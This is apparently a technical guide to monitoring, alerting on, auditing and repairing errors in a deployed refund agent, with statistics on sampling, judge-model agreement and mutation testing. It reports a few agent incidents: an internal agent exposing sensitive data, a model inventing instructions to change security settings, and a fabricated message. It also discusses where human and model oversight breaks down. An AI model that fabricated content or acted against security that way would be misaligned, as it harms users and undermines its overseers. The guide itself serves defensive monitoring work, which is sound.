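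Even a well-chosen error budget can hide a repeated error, because it counts all failures together. The discount error affects 5% of runs. At a 90% target, its burn rate is 0.5, so if it were the only error, the shop could lose €9,600 a month and still have half its error budget left. The team can use the budget to decide whether the agent as a whole is reliable enough, but it needs a separate count of each error to notice when one is getting worse.

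### Errors that need an alert the first time

A single case should raise an alert if the agent sends a customer's refund to someone else's bank account or shows one customer another's address. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. With a daily count of errors, the company would have found out even later.

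Alerting at the first occurrence requires a very accurate check. Jarmak calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. The refund agent makes about 2,000 model and tool calls a day, so checking each call with the same false-alarm rate would interrupt someone about 20 times a day. Checking all 12,000 monthly runs with only one false alarm a month would require a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. Code that compares the destination account with the one on the order can come close to that rate, but the judge models in the earlier tests can't.

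An alert may also come too late to prevent harm. Google makes this point about rare, valuable requests, where it can make sense to investigate every failure. For the refund agent, code should block the payment to the wrong account and then alert a person to find out why the agent attempted it.

### Alerts for one version or one group

An overall count can hide a fault that affects only part of the traffic, as it did when Anthropic sent a small share of requests to the wrong servers. Suppose the team tries new instructions on 10% of requests, and wrongful refusals in this group rise from 1% to 10%, or from 0.4 to 4 a day.

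| Rule | False alarm, per day | Detects the fault on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures among all 400 runs | 0.8% | 24% |
| 3 failures among the 40 runs with new instructions | 0.8% | 76% |

The separate rule is about three times as likely to catch the fault on the first day, without raising more false alarms. It also shows the team where to look.

But tracking fifty counts separately for four versions in five countries takes 1,000 rules. If each has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm per day, together they would raise eight a day on average. The team can limit this by separating versions only in the weeks after a new release, and countries only for errors that have differed between them before. Google advises against choosing alert settings by hand for every service and recommends grouping services into a few classes that share settings. The refund team could use one acceptable time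 between false alarms as the shared setting, and software could calculate each group's threshold from that time and the group's traffic.

### Who gets the alert

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends interrupting someone only when a problem is urgent, new and something they can act on, and when the response requires thought. If the response is always the same, software should carry it out. The text adds that people can react with urgency only a few times a day before they tire.

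AWS recommends a separate route for each type of problem. Poor performance triggers an automatic investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a human reviewer, and anything relevant to security goes to someone immediately. At the refund desk, the routes might look like this.

| Event | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to an account not on the order | Block the payment and call someone at once | Engineer on duty |
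| Five failed runs in a row | Call someone at once and send new requests to staff | Engineer on duty |
| Ten wrongful refusals in a day | Ticket for the next working day | Developer of the refund agent |
| CUSUM alarm on lookup failures | Ticket for the next working day | Team that maintains the order database |
| Failed tool call that the agent corrects itself | Weekly report, no alert | Developer of the refund agent |

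Each rule needs a named owner, because when an alert goes to a shared mailbox, everyone can assume someone else will handle it. Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of incidents reported by monitors at Microsoft reached the right team at the first attempt, compared with 85.7% of those reported by people, partly because a monitor can put the name of the failing service in the incident's title. Incidents with a linked troubleshooting guide also took less time to resolve, although this may be partly because engineers write guides for problems they already understand.

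Chen and colleagues also show that monitors worked less well for generative AI services than for other cloud services. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in the others, and the false-alarm rates were 11.0% and 3.8%, respectively. Their data end in February 2024, when almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

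#### Merging duplicates

One fault often sets off several alert rules. If the lookup tool stops working, the shop may get alerts about timeouts, refusals, empty replies and the error budget within the same hour. In Google's example, a service that loses 10% of its error budget in five minutes meets three burn-rate conditions at once, so someone gets three notifications unless the software suppresses the extra ones.

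Failures with the same cause should produce one ticket. Sentry's *Automate AI agent error triage with Claude Routines* gives an example in which a model reviewed 400 conversations and found a tool error in 83 of them. The agent had corrected most of these errors by retrying. The reviewing model filed a single ticket listing the causes and error rates. An alert for every tool error would have produced at least 83 notifications, mostly about runs that ended well.

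*AlertGuardian* (2026) reports on merging at a much larger scale, on an online gaming platform where more than 10,000 rules produced about 300,000 alerts a day. Its filter reduced these to about 15,000. A model then decides, for each minute's remaining alerts, whether engineers need to act, with a reported accuracy of 98%. At one decision a minute, it would still make about 29 wrong decisions a day, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of these are missed problems. The system also proposed over 300 changes to the rules, and engineers adopted almost 100. Fixing a bad rule prevents its false alarms, so the filter no longer has to remove them every day.

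Merging can also hide a new fault. If the fault has the same symptom as an old one, the software may add it to a ticket that everyone has learned to ignore. The refund team can guard against this by reopening a ticket when its daily count rises enough to meet the thresholds for a new error.

### When reviewers get too many alerts

People who receive too many alerts start to examine them less carefully. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how security analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign. Srikumar and Nguyen report burnout among 71% of staff in such centres. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the decline in scrutiny "oversight saturation" and points out that it can develop long before a failure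 reveals it. Reviewers still approve or reject every case, so a dashboard would show no difference.

Engineers on Google's database service Bigtable received so many alerts that they spent much of their time searching for the few that required action, and they often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily lowered its performance target and turned off email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Google believes the service improved as a result. This is one company's account and includes no figures, but it shows that turning off alerts can be a reasonable response to having too many.

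*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the effect with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. In the simulation, a guard selects which actions to send to a human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of cases exceeds a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, reliability is 60% at the 45th case.

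| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in each case, but Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption about fatigue. No human reviewers took part, so the refund team can't use the percentages to work out how many alerts its staff can handle. Some experimental evidence does support selecting cases. In a 2025 experiment cited by Jarmak, sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with sending every case, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%.

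A simple estimate of how many alerts the team can review is still useful. If one person has two hours a day for alerts and needs ten minutes for each, the team can review 12 a day. The judge model in the first refund example flagged 35 runs a day. The team can rank these by possible loss, read the top ten or so carefully, and use the remaining time to read a random sample of the others. This is safer than skimming all 35 if the team records which flags nobody read.

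### When the alarm itself fails

Alarms are software and can fail without anyone noticing. In Wu's assistant, the gateway that connects the agent to its messaging channels was down for nine hours. Three alarms should have reported it:

- A filter for quiet hours suppressed messages on both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies.
- A program that regularly checked the connection wrote a warning to a log but notified nobody.
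- The restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked again.

The number of alarms is a poor measure of safety. If three alarms each fail independently one time in ten, all three will fail at once one time in a thousand. But if they all send their messages through a filter that blocks them for eight hours a day, all three will be silent a third of the time.

In another incident, a malformed character crashed the program that monitored Wu's system. The program was down for seven days, and nothing else checked whether it was running. It now updates a small file at regular intervals, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file gets too old.

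#### Alerts that arrive without a cause

An alert can also reach someone and still be useless because it omits the cause of the error. On two consecutive days, Wu's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider had become unavailable, and the daytime jobs had used up the free quota of its replacement. The replacement provider's response included this explanation, but it was lost as the error passed through three programs. The first wrapped the response in a general 502 error, the second ignored the text inside it, and the third passed on only the code and its standard name. Wu now requires every program to preserve the original cause when it reports an error.

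An alert to the refund team should contain the error count and its normal level, the affected version and group, the original error message, a few example traces and a link to instructions. An alert that reads "Ten wrongful refusals today, usually four, nine of them since this morning's prompt change" gives the owner a place to start investigating, unlike one that reads only "Refund agent: threshold exceeded".

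#### A path that does not depend on the agent

After the nine-hour outage, Wu required alerts about the gateway to use a channel that still works when the gateway fails. The same reasoning applies to every part the agent needs. If the refund agent's own software counts the failures and sends the alerts, a crash stops both the counting and the alerts. If a judge model from the agent's provider grades the runs, an outage at that provider stops both the agent and the grading. The job that raises the alert should run on a different machine, read the shop's own database and use a separate messaging service.

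Alerts should also stay out of the agent's conversation. In another incident, Wu's system stored an alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded to the alert and invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Software now removes alerts from the history before the model receives it.

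An independent path must also check whether a lack of alerts means that the monitoring has failed. The job that counts wrongful refusals can send a signal every hour to an outside service, which calls the engineer on duty if the signal doesn't arrive. A count of zero can also reveal a broken check. If wrongful refusals average four a day, a day with none occurs by chance about once in 55 days, but two in a row occur only about once in eight years. Two such days therefore probably mean that the counting has stopped, unless the team has just repaired the error.

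Wu tests each new guard by causing the fault it should detect and checking that the guard responds. The refund team can do the same by creating ten wrongful refusals in one day in a test system and checking that the alert reaches the named owner. It should repeat the test at night, because a test at noon would not reveal a problem with a quiet-hours filter like Wu's.

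## What should a regular audit examine?

Because a regular audit doesn't wait for an alert, it can find errors that no alert rule covers. Laws require some operators to audit their agents, but a team can also do it for its own use. Suppose the refund shop audits its agent once a month. The agent handles about 12,000 requests in that time, and the staff have time to read 300 traces.

### Choosing the runs

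| Part | Runs | How the team chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | Every request of the month has the same chance | Errors nobody expected |
| Known risks | 60 | 20 each from discounted orders, requests close to the 30-day limit and a new type of product | Errors somebody suspects |
| Doubtful successes | 20 | No check examined the result, or the agent repeated a step for no visible reason | Faults that the existing checks pass |
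| Recent failures | 20 | The latest from complaints, alerts and accounting corrections | Causes |

The team should draw the random sample from the shop's own list of refund requests, because a run that crashed may have left no trace. A request without a trace is itself a finding. Jarmak warns that evaluation software often removes timeouts and malformed outputs before anyone looks at them, and recommends keeping each removed run with the reason for its removal. She also wants the sample to include doubtful successes, because otherwise only the problems that current checks already detect would count as failures.

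*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a random audit with known selection probabilities as the default when a team can pay for human labels. The audit's validity depends on how the sample is drawn, which the team controls. The alternative, correcting a judge model's grades, depends on the judge making errors at the same rate everywhere. The paper cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18–48% among the longest third.

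If some runs are more likely to be selected than others, as when the team reads more of the flagged runs, the team should record each run's chance of selection so that it can weight the results. Weighting can't make up for runs that had no chance of selection, such as night-time requests when staff pick only from daytime traffic. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every run the same chance produced a variance only about 8% above that of the best possible allocation, so a team loses little precision by using this simpler method.

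Even a perfect sample contains only situations that have already occurred. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) deals with situations that the agent would often meet but that are rare in the operating logs. It uses a limited budget for extra runs that target these situations, and combines the results with the logs. If the shop is about to start selling gift cards, the auditor could send the agent a few dozen prepared gift card requests, since last month's traces contain hardly any.

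### How many runs to read

If an error occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n random runs include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs in 0.5% of runs, a random sample of 200 runs has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of including at least one run with the error. To raise that chance to 95%, the team needs to sample 598 runs. This comes from the formula n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where n is the sample size and p is the share of runs with the error.

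| Share of runs with the error | Chance that 200 runs include it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |

The discount error occurs in 5% of runs, so the first month's sample would almost certainly include it. An error in 0.5% of runs could take three months to turn up, and by then it would have affected about 180 customers.

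A targeted sample is much more efficient if the team guesses correctly where the error occurs. Suppose the 0.5% error occurs only on discounted orders, which make up 5% of requests. It then affects 10% of discounted orders, and the team needs to read only 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the error instead occurs only on orders paid by gift card, those 29 runs are wasted, and the team can find the error only through the random sample.

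#### The rule of three

The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. Suppose the team reads n random runs and finds no example of an error. The upper 95% bound on its true share is the value of p at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an audit finds no cases of an error, the 95% upper bound on the error's rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs checked, which is known as the rule of three. After 200 clean runs the bound is 1.5%, so an agent that completes 12,000 runs a month could still be making the error 180 times a month. After 600 clean runs it is 0.5%, or 60 times a month.

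The rule assumes that the reader notices the error whenever it occurs and that the agent stays the same. If readers notice it only three times out of four, the bound rises to 3 / (0.75 × n), which is 2% for 200 runs. If the shop changes the agent's instructions mid-month, runs from before the change provide little evidence about the new version.

Teams should also decide on the sample size before they start reading. Checking the results after every few runs and stopping once the confidence interval for the error rate looks narrow enough can make the interval less reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated the usual 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider on average. A monthly audit with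 a fixed sample avoids the problem within each month, but a team that reacts to the first alarming month out of twelve is also making repeated checks.

### Reading the traces

Jarmak begins with the twenty most recent failed runs. A reviewer follows each run from the request to the end, takes free-form notes, and identifies the first upstream failure for which the trace gives evidence. Besides testing the agent, this first batch also tests whether the traces record enough to diagnose its failures. If the reviewer can't tell which delivery date the agent saw, for example, the team should start recording it before anyone reads another eighty runs.

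The reader then expands the collection to about a hundred runs that differ in task, outcome, model version, length and tools. She groups her notes into roughly five to ten classes only after reading these runs, because a reader who starts from ready-made classes tends to see only those. She picks the runs for variety, so the share of runs in each class doesn't show how common that class is in live traffic. According to Jarmak, the procedure rests on one observational study and one method published by practitioners, and neither shows that the procedure improves an agent. The refund team could follow it in its first audit and in later months look mainly for runs that fit none of the classes.

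#### Two readers for part of the sample

A second person should read perhaps 60 of the 300 runs without seeing the first reader's labels. Suppose that among these 60 the first reader finds eight faulty runs, the second finds six, and five are on both lists. The second reader caught five of the first reader's eight, or 62.5%. If she catches the same share of all faulty runs, the 60 contain about 6 / 0.625 = 9.6 of them. Together the two readers found nine, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is too low if both readers overlook the same thing, such as the difference between list price and amount charged.

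The percentage of runs on which two readers agree can be misleading when faults are rare. Jarmak gives an example with 100 runs in which both readers pass 85, both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of runs. But each reader fails 10% of the runs, so if they had picked those at random they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

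κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Two readers who pass every run agree 100% of the time, and kappa is then undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

Disagreements between readers are worth recording. Suppose a customer writes on day 30 and the agent refuses the request on day 31. One reader calls the refusal correct and the other calls it wrong, because the shop's rule doesn't specify which date counts. Rereading the trace won't settle this, so the shop has to change the rule. Jarmak advises revising the definitions in such cases and keeping the original labels, so that later readers can see what changed.

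The audit report should state how the team chose the runs, how many requests had no trace, and how many faulty runs the team found for each cause. For known errors that didn't appear, it should give the upper bound. It should also list the disagreements and any questions the team couldn't answer from the traces.

### Wu's scorecard

Wu used the word "audit" more narrowly, for software that runs a fixed list of 827 checks on his assistant every day. Partway through his study, he reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the audit had performed.

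| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the audit, as it stood before the incident, have fully prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Could it have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did the error belong to a category nobody had thought to check? | 12 of 15 |
| Would the checks added afterwards block a return, at least by half? | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that audits prevent known errors from returning but don't predict new ones. He argues convincingly that a list of checks contains only what its writers have thought of, so running it more carefully doesn't extend it to new kinds of error. A developer at Sentry came to the same view after the conference assistant made up its famous speakers.

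The numbers are weaker evidence than they look because Wu included only silent failures. An error that the audit fully prevented could not qualify, so the selection rule almost guarantees a score close to zero. The table would be the same if the audit had stopped 30 other errors before they did any harm. Even if the 15 incidents were a fair sample, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the audit's prevention rate at 3/15, or 20%.

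The figure of 13 out of 15 is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks about what those checks would do. They may be right, but nobody independent has repeated either the marking or the classification of the incidents, and a second system might have a very different record. A better test would freeze the checks in several systems, have outsiders look for errors in random runs for some months, and count how many of those errors the checks had also flagged.

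Some evidence suggests that fixed checks can cover slightly more than the errors a team has already seen. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator of another system compared her accumulated checks with 84 items from established security guidance and found that the checks already covered 69 (82%). All 84 were known to other people, so this doesn't show that her checks could catch an entirely new error. But the comparison did reveal 15 gaps without her having to wait for incidents to expose them. Wu tested his checks by deliberately damaging his system in 16 ways, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after he had added new ones for the blind spots.

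The scorecard also provides little evidence about audits in which people read random runs. Reading doesn't depend on a list of known errors, and it uncovered most of the silent failures in Wu's own records. The refund team needs automated checks as well as reading, because only software can apply 827 checks every day.

### Testing the checks with deliberate faults

If a check never flags anything, the agent may be healthy or the check may be broken. Wu's audit software read each check's code from a particular field in a configuration file, but the code for 67 of the checks was in a field with a different name. For months, the software ran an empty program for each of these checks, got no error and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem when he deliberately introduced a fault to test a new check and the check didn't flag it.

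An earlier bug in the same software had a similar effect. The summary counted checks that failed but ignored those that crashed, so it showed that all rules held while some checks weren't working. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* found two similar faults. One audit had stopped running without causing a failure, and a report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result. If 90 of 100 checks run and 88 pass, such a report shows a 98% pass rate, although 12 checks failed or never ran.

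Dar describes a format that prevents much of this. Each check in Taxi has four possible outcomes: success, fail, skip and error. If no runs match the check's conditions, the result is a skip, because the check has tested nothing. The author of a check can list past runs known to be faulty. Taxi applies the check to those first and reports an error if the check doesn't flag them. For the refund agent, the check on overpayments would have to flag last month's €80 refund before its result for this month's runs counted.

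Old examples can't show whether the check still receives current data, so the team also needs live tests. In a test copy of the system, someone changes the payment from €64 to €80, confirms that the wrong amount went through, and looks for the flag. They then undo the change and check that the flag disappears. Testers can easily forget to confirm that the fault occurred. When Jarmak tests recovery by killing an agent's process partway through a step, she treats the trial as invalid unless the record shows that the kill happened where she planned.

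The trace also mustn't reveal which runs contain planted faults. The software in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) inserts faults between the agent and its tools, and records each one in a separate file outside the trace. If the refund team labelled its planted runs "test" in the trace, a judge model could learn to flag the label rather than the fault.

#### Scoring a whole set of checks

Software engineers call this approach mutation testing. They make many small faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines the share detected as the mutation score. If the refund team plants 20 different faults and its checks catch 14, the score is 70%, and the six misses show where to add checks.

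Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the method to ten systems of cooperating agents. They created 1,084 mutants, for example by removing a tool restriction or a handoff between agents, and ran the agents 29,601 times. The best ordinary test suite caught 72% of the mutants when it checked for changes in how the agents worked together, and 56% when it checked for forbidden tool calls. A team that relied on that suite could miss the loss of a safety restriction nearly half the time.

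Planted faults can also be used to test judge models and human readers. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a judge model detected an average of 74.3 out of 89 faults planted in conversation traces, or 83%. The refund team could mix ten altered traces into the 300 that its staff read each month. The result would probably overstate the readers' detection rate somewhat, since planted faults tend to be easier to spot than natural ones. A mutation score, like Wu's list of checks, also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include.

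Wu's audit software used to repair the differences it found between the planned and the actual job schedule. Because of a bug, it created the same duplicate job three times, so he now lets the audit observe the system but never change it.

### Audits by language models

A model can read all 12,000 traces, which no refund team can do. Dar describes recurring reports in which a model investigates every run since the last report. The model is instructed to put the most surprising behaviour first, read small batches in full, and take every number from a query made during that investigation. Wu has a model criticise the previous day's messages. The model found a fabricated message and other real faults, but it also had two bugs. One gave it incomplete samples, so it wrongly reported that messages had been cut off.

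The team should test the auditing model with deliberate faults, as it would any other check. It should also keep the model's instructions fixed from month to month, or record when they change. Mohammadi stores a digital fingerprint of every judge prompt, so an unnoticed edit makes a test fail.

Using several models seems a natural way to cover one model's blind spots, but it works less well than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their votes carry as much information as

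k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was hardly better than the best single model, and on two other sets of questions it was worse.

Newer models make fewer errors, but more of their errors are ones that other models also make. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help, since errors were about as correlated among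 models from one provider as among models from several.

Neither study used agent traces, so the exact correlations may not apply to refunds, but Dar's security test suggests that agents share errors too. Even with the repository whose labels he doubts excluded, all four agents were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 if their errors had been independent. Suppose two models used in an audit each miss 20% of faulty runs. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same run 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, that rises to 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 13%. If the shared misses all belong to one repeated error, both models may miss it in every monthly audit.

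Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the two groups. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share.

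The refund team can get those labels from the monthly random sample, provided that the readers don't see the models' verdicts first. The runs to study are those that every model passed but a person marked as faulty. If the team reads 200 runs chosen at random from those the models passed and finds no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for the faulty share of that group, with 95% confidence, even if the models all miss the same faults.

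## How does a team keep a fixed error from returning?

Suppose the refund team adds an alert rule that compares each payment with the amount charged. On its first day the rule flags 20 runs, all for discounted orders, and the traces show that the agent sent the list price to the payment tool. The table lists the steps from the alert until the team can close the ticket.

| Step | For the list-price error | Finished when |
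|---|---|---|
| Contain | Code stops any refund above the amount charged and passes the case to staff | No overpayment leaves the shop |
| Correct | Staff search all past payments for overpaid refunds | Every affected order has a decision |
| Find the cause | Compare traces of discounted and full-price orders | The team can produce the error at will |
| Change | The payment tool takes the amount from the order database | Another developer has reviewed the change |
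| Replay | Run the old and new versions on saved cases | The new version passes cases that the old one fails |
| Release gradually | Send 10% of requests to the new version | Enough discounted orders have gone through |
| Watch | Count attempts to overpay | The count stays at zero for an agreed period |

The team blocks the €80 payments before diagnosing the error because the shop is losing €320 a day. The block sends about 20 cases a day to staff, which costs €240 at €12 each, so it's a poor permanent solution. No customer now gets €80, even if the agent still tries to pay it, so the number of wrong payments falls to zero before anyone has repaired the agent. The team therefore has to count the attempts that the block stops.

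Staff should start the search for affected orders from the payment records, since the shop may have deleted older traces, and go back to the agent's first day. Recovering €16 from a customer at a cost of €12 is hardly worthwhile, so the shop may only correct its accounts. But customers who gave up after a wrongful refusal won't write again, so staff have to contact them.

### Repairing more than the trigger

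In Wu's terms, the trigger here is a discount, the flaw is a payment tool that accepts any amount from the model, and the gap was the missing comparison with the amount charged. Every recurrence in Wu's records followed a fix that dealt only with the trigger. Adding a sentence about discounts to the agent's instructions would be such a fix. Having the payment tool read the amount from the order database would fix the flaw, because the model would no longer supply the amount.

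A repair can also fix a real fault that isn't causing the error. Wu once fixed a file ownership fault that had nothing to do with the permission error he was investigating, and he noticed only because the measurement he was watching didn't change. Another of his fixes, a helper program meant to retry failed operations, caused a new problem by returning an exit code that silently stopped about twenty scripts partway through.

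### Why a replay differs from the original run

If the team sends an old customer message to the new agent, the lookup will return different data because the order now has a refund on it, and a live payment tool could pay the customer twice. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay, in which the agent reasons again but receives the recorded tool results. It proposes replaying 50 past cases with a new model to see how often the verdict stays the same.

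Replaying recorded responses works only while the agent makes the same calls. In the recorded run, the agent requested a refund of €80 and got a confirmation for that amount. The repaired agent requests €64, and the record contains no response to that request. If the software returns the old confirmation, the agent may tell the customer that the shop paid €80, or try to reverse the payment. The rest of the run then depends on a result that would never have occurred. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, therefore asks for an explicit rule for calls that the record doesn't cover. The refund team could answer these calls from a test copy of the shop's database, resetting the copy before each attempt.

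Outputs also vary when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian ran several models repeatedly on synthetic financial cases. On 50 cases about faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts 84% of the time, but used the same sequence of tools only 26% of the time. In one case, all three attempts quarantined the record, but only one called the tool that escalates to a person, a difference that comparing decisions alone would have missed.

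Like pass^k, agreement falls as the number of attempts grows. A single replay is therefore weak evidence of whether a change fixed the error or broke something else.

### Turning a group of failures into a test

Developers often inspect traces while debugging, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that these checks rarely become reusable tests, partly because the software for viewing traces is separate from the software for testing.

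In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) turn a recorded incident into a test by a method they call cut-point replay. The developer chooses which model calls, tool calls and routing decisions run live with new code, and the software takes the rest from the record. In one incident, a payment tool issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. The test supplies the model's recorded request, runs the payment tool live and checks that the tool rejects it. If every step came from the record, the payment tool would never run, and the test would show the wrong refund even after the tool was fixed.

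In all six of their incidents, the faulty tool failed the test and the repaired tool passed. But each incident had only three steps and a simulated model, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference to the outcome for the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have detected them. One trace tests one input, so the refund team needs several cases from the group:

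1. Take five failed runs with different products and discounts, and write five new requests that keep the discount and change everything else.
2. Add cases that the repair might break, such as a full-price order and an order with two discount codes.
3. State the expected outcome, which is one refund of the amount charged, the same amount in the reply and no other change to the database.
4. Run the old version. If it passes the discounted cases, the test doesn't reproduce the error.

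If the repair is in the payment tool, this test can reuse the same model request every time. If the repair is in the instructions, the team has to run the model live and repeat each case. *AgentAssay* allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. It estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. Fifty scenarios would then take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000–75,000 if each run of a complex agent costs $5–15. The list-price error is much cheaper to test because the old version fails on every discounted order, so a few correct runs are enough to show a difference.

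The team also needs a rule for accepting a change. In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues test each change on the set of tasks from which the model learned about its failures and on another set that it never saw. They accept a change only if it improves the result on at least one set and worsens neither, so they reject a change that raises the total but worsens the result on one set.

This rule is better at blocking changes with harmful side effects than changes that do nothing. If chance moves each score up or down equally often, a change with no effect passes at least a quarter of the time (½ × ½). Zhang and colleagues repeat the runs when results vary, which makes harmful changes easier to spot but doesn't much reduce how often useless ones pass. When fixing a known error, the refund team should also require the changed agent to pass the cases built from that error.

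### Which runs prove that the fix worked

With 10% of traffic, the new version handles 40 requests a day, but only about two involve a discount. The team can't tell from the other 38 whether the list-price error is gone, just as hundreds of uninterrupted sessions would not have revealed Anthropic's bug in resumed sessions.

The table uses the audit's sample-size formula to give a number of runs for each of the team's four errors, counting only runs that could trigger that error. If an error were still as frequent as before, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing that many runs in a row without it.

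| Error | Failures per opportunity before the fix | Clean opportunities needed | Time at 10% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds list price | 100% | 1 | half a day |
| Lookup fails on hyphens | 75% | 3 | 3–4 days |
| Agent counts from order date | 25% | 11 | 19 days |
| Payment tool hangs | 5% | 59 | 14 days |

These numbers rule out only an error as frequent as before. The error could still occur less often, for example if the repair works for percentage discounts but fails for fixed-amount vouchers. To show that it affects less than 1% of discounted orders, the team needs about 300 discounted orders without the error, by the rule of three, which takes 15 days at full traffic. Among 300 clean runs of any kind, only about 15 would involve a discount, so the team could show only that the error affects less than 18% of discounted orders.

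The team doesn't know every condition that makes payments hang. If they hang only during the payment provider's monthly maintenance, 59 clean payments from other days don't show that the repair works. This is a good reason to keep the old version running on the remaining traffic during the trial. If payments stop hanging in both versions, the repair probably isn't the cause.

The team keeps the overpayment check in place after full release. The repaired refund agent should never try to overpay, so a single attempt is enough to reopen the ticket. Dar describes how a coding agent can draft such checks by reading recent code changes, finding the bug fixes among them and working out what each old bug would look like in a trace.

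### Wu's record of fixes

The same error can also return elsewhere. Wu fixed a program that used a library without importing it. Two days later, an automated tool added similar code to eight other programs, again without the import. The code failed in all eight, but a guard caught the failures and skipped the validation the code should have performed, so every test still passed.

In Wu's account, a team first repairs the error in one place, then writes a general rule, then turns the rule into an automatic scan of all the code. A written rule helps only developers who remember it. When the study ended on 11 June 2026, Wu had 23 rules and 14 scans. No error covered by a scan had recurred, and every recorded recurrence involved an error that had been repaired in one place but had not led to a rule or scan.

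The study observed the scans only briefly, for at most nine weeks for a scan prompted by the earliest incident and nine days for one prompted by the last. Even if the 14 scans represent 14 independent lessons, zero recurrences are compatible with a true recurrence rate of about 19% over a similar period. The lessons that became scans may also be the easiest to express in code. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

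Scanning still takes less work than finding the same error eight more times. The refund team could search the tools of all the shop's agents for any that pay out an amount chosen by a model. An agent that handles exchanges may well have such a tool.

### Rolling back and trying again

Software can also repair a single run before the customer sees the result. Dubey tested this on 55 wrong runs that his checks had flagged in a set of 120. The software returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the model continued from there, with or without a hint.

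| Hint after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 16% | 14.7 |
| Which check failed, without values | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general request to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| What the check found, with values | 36% | 8.1 |
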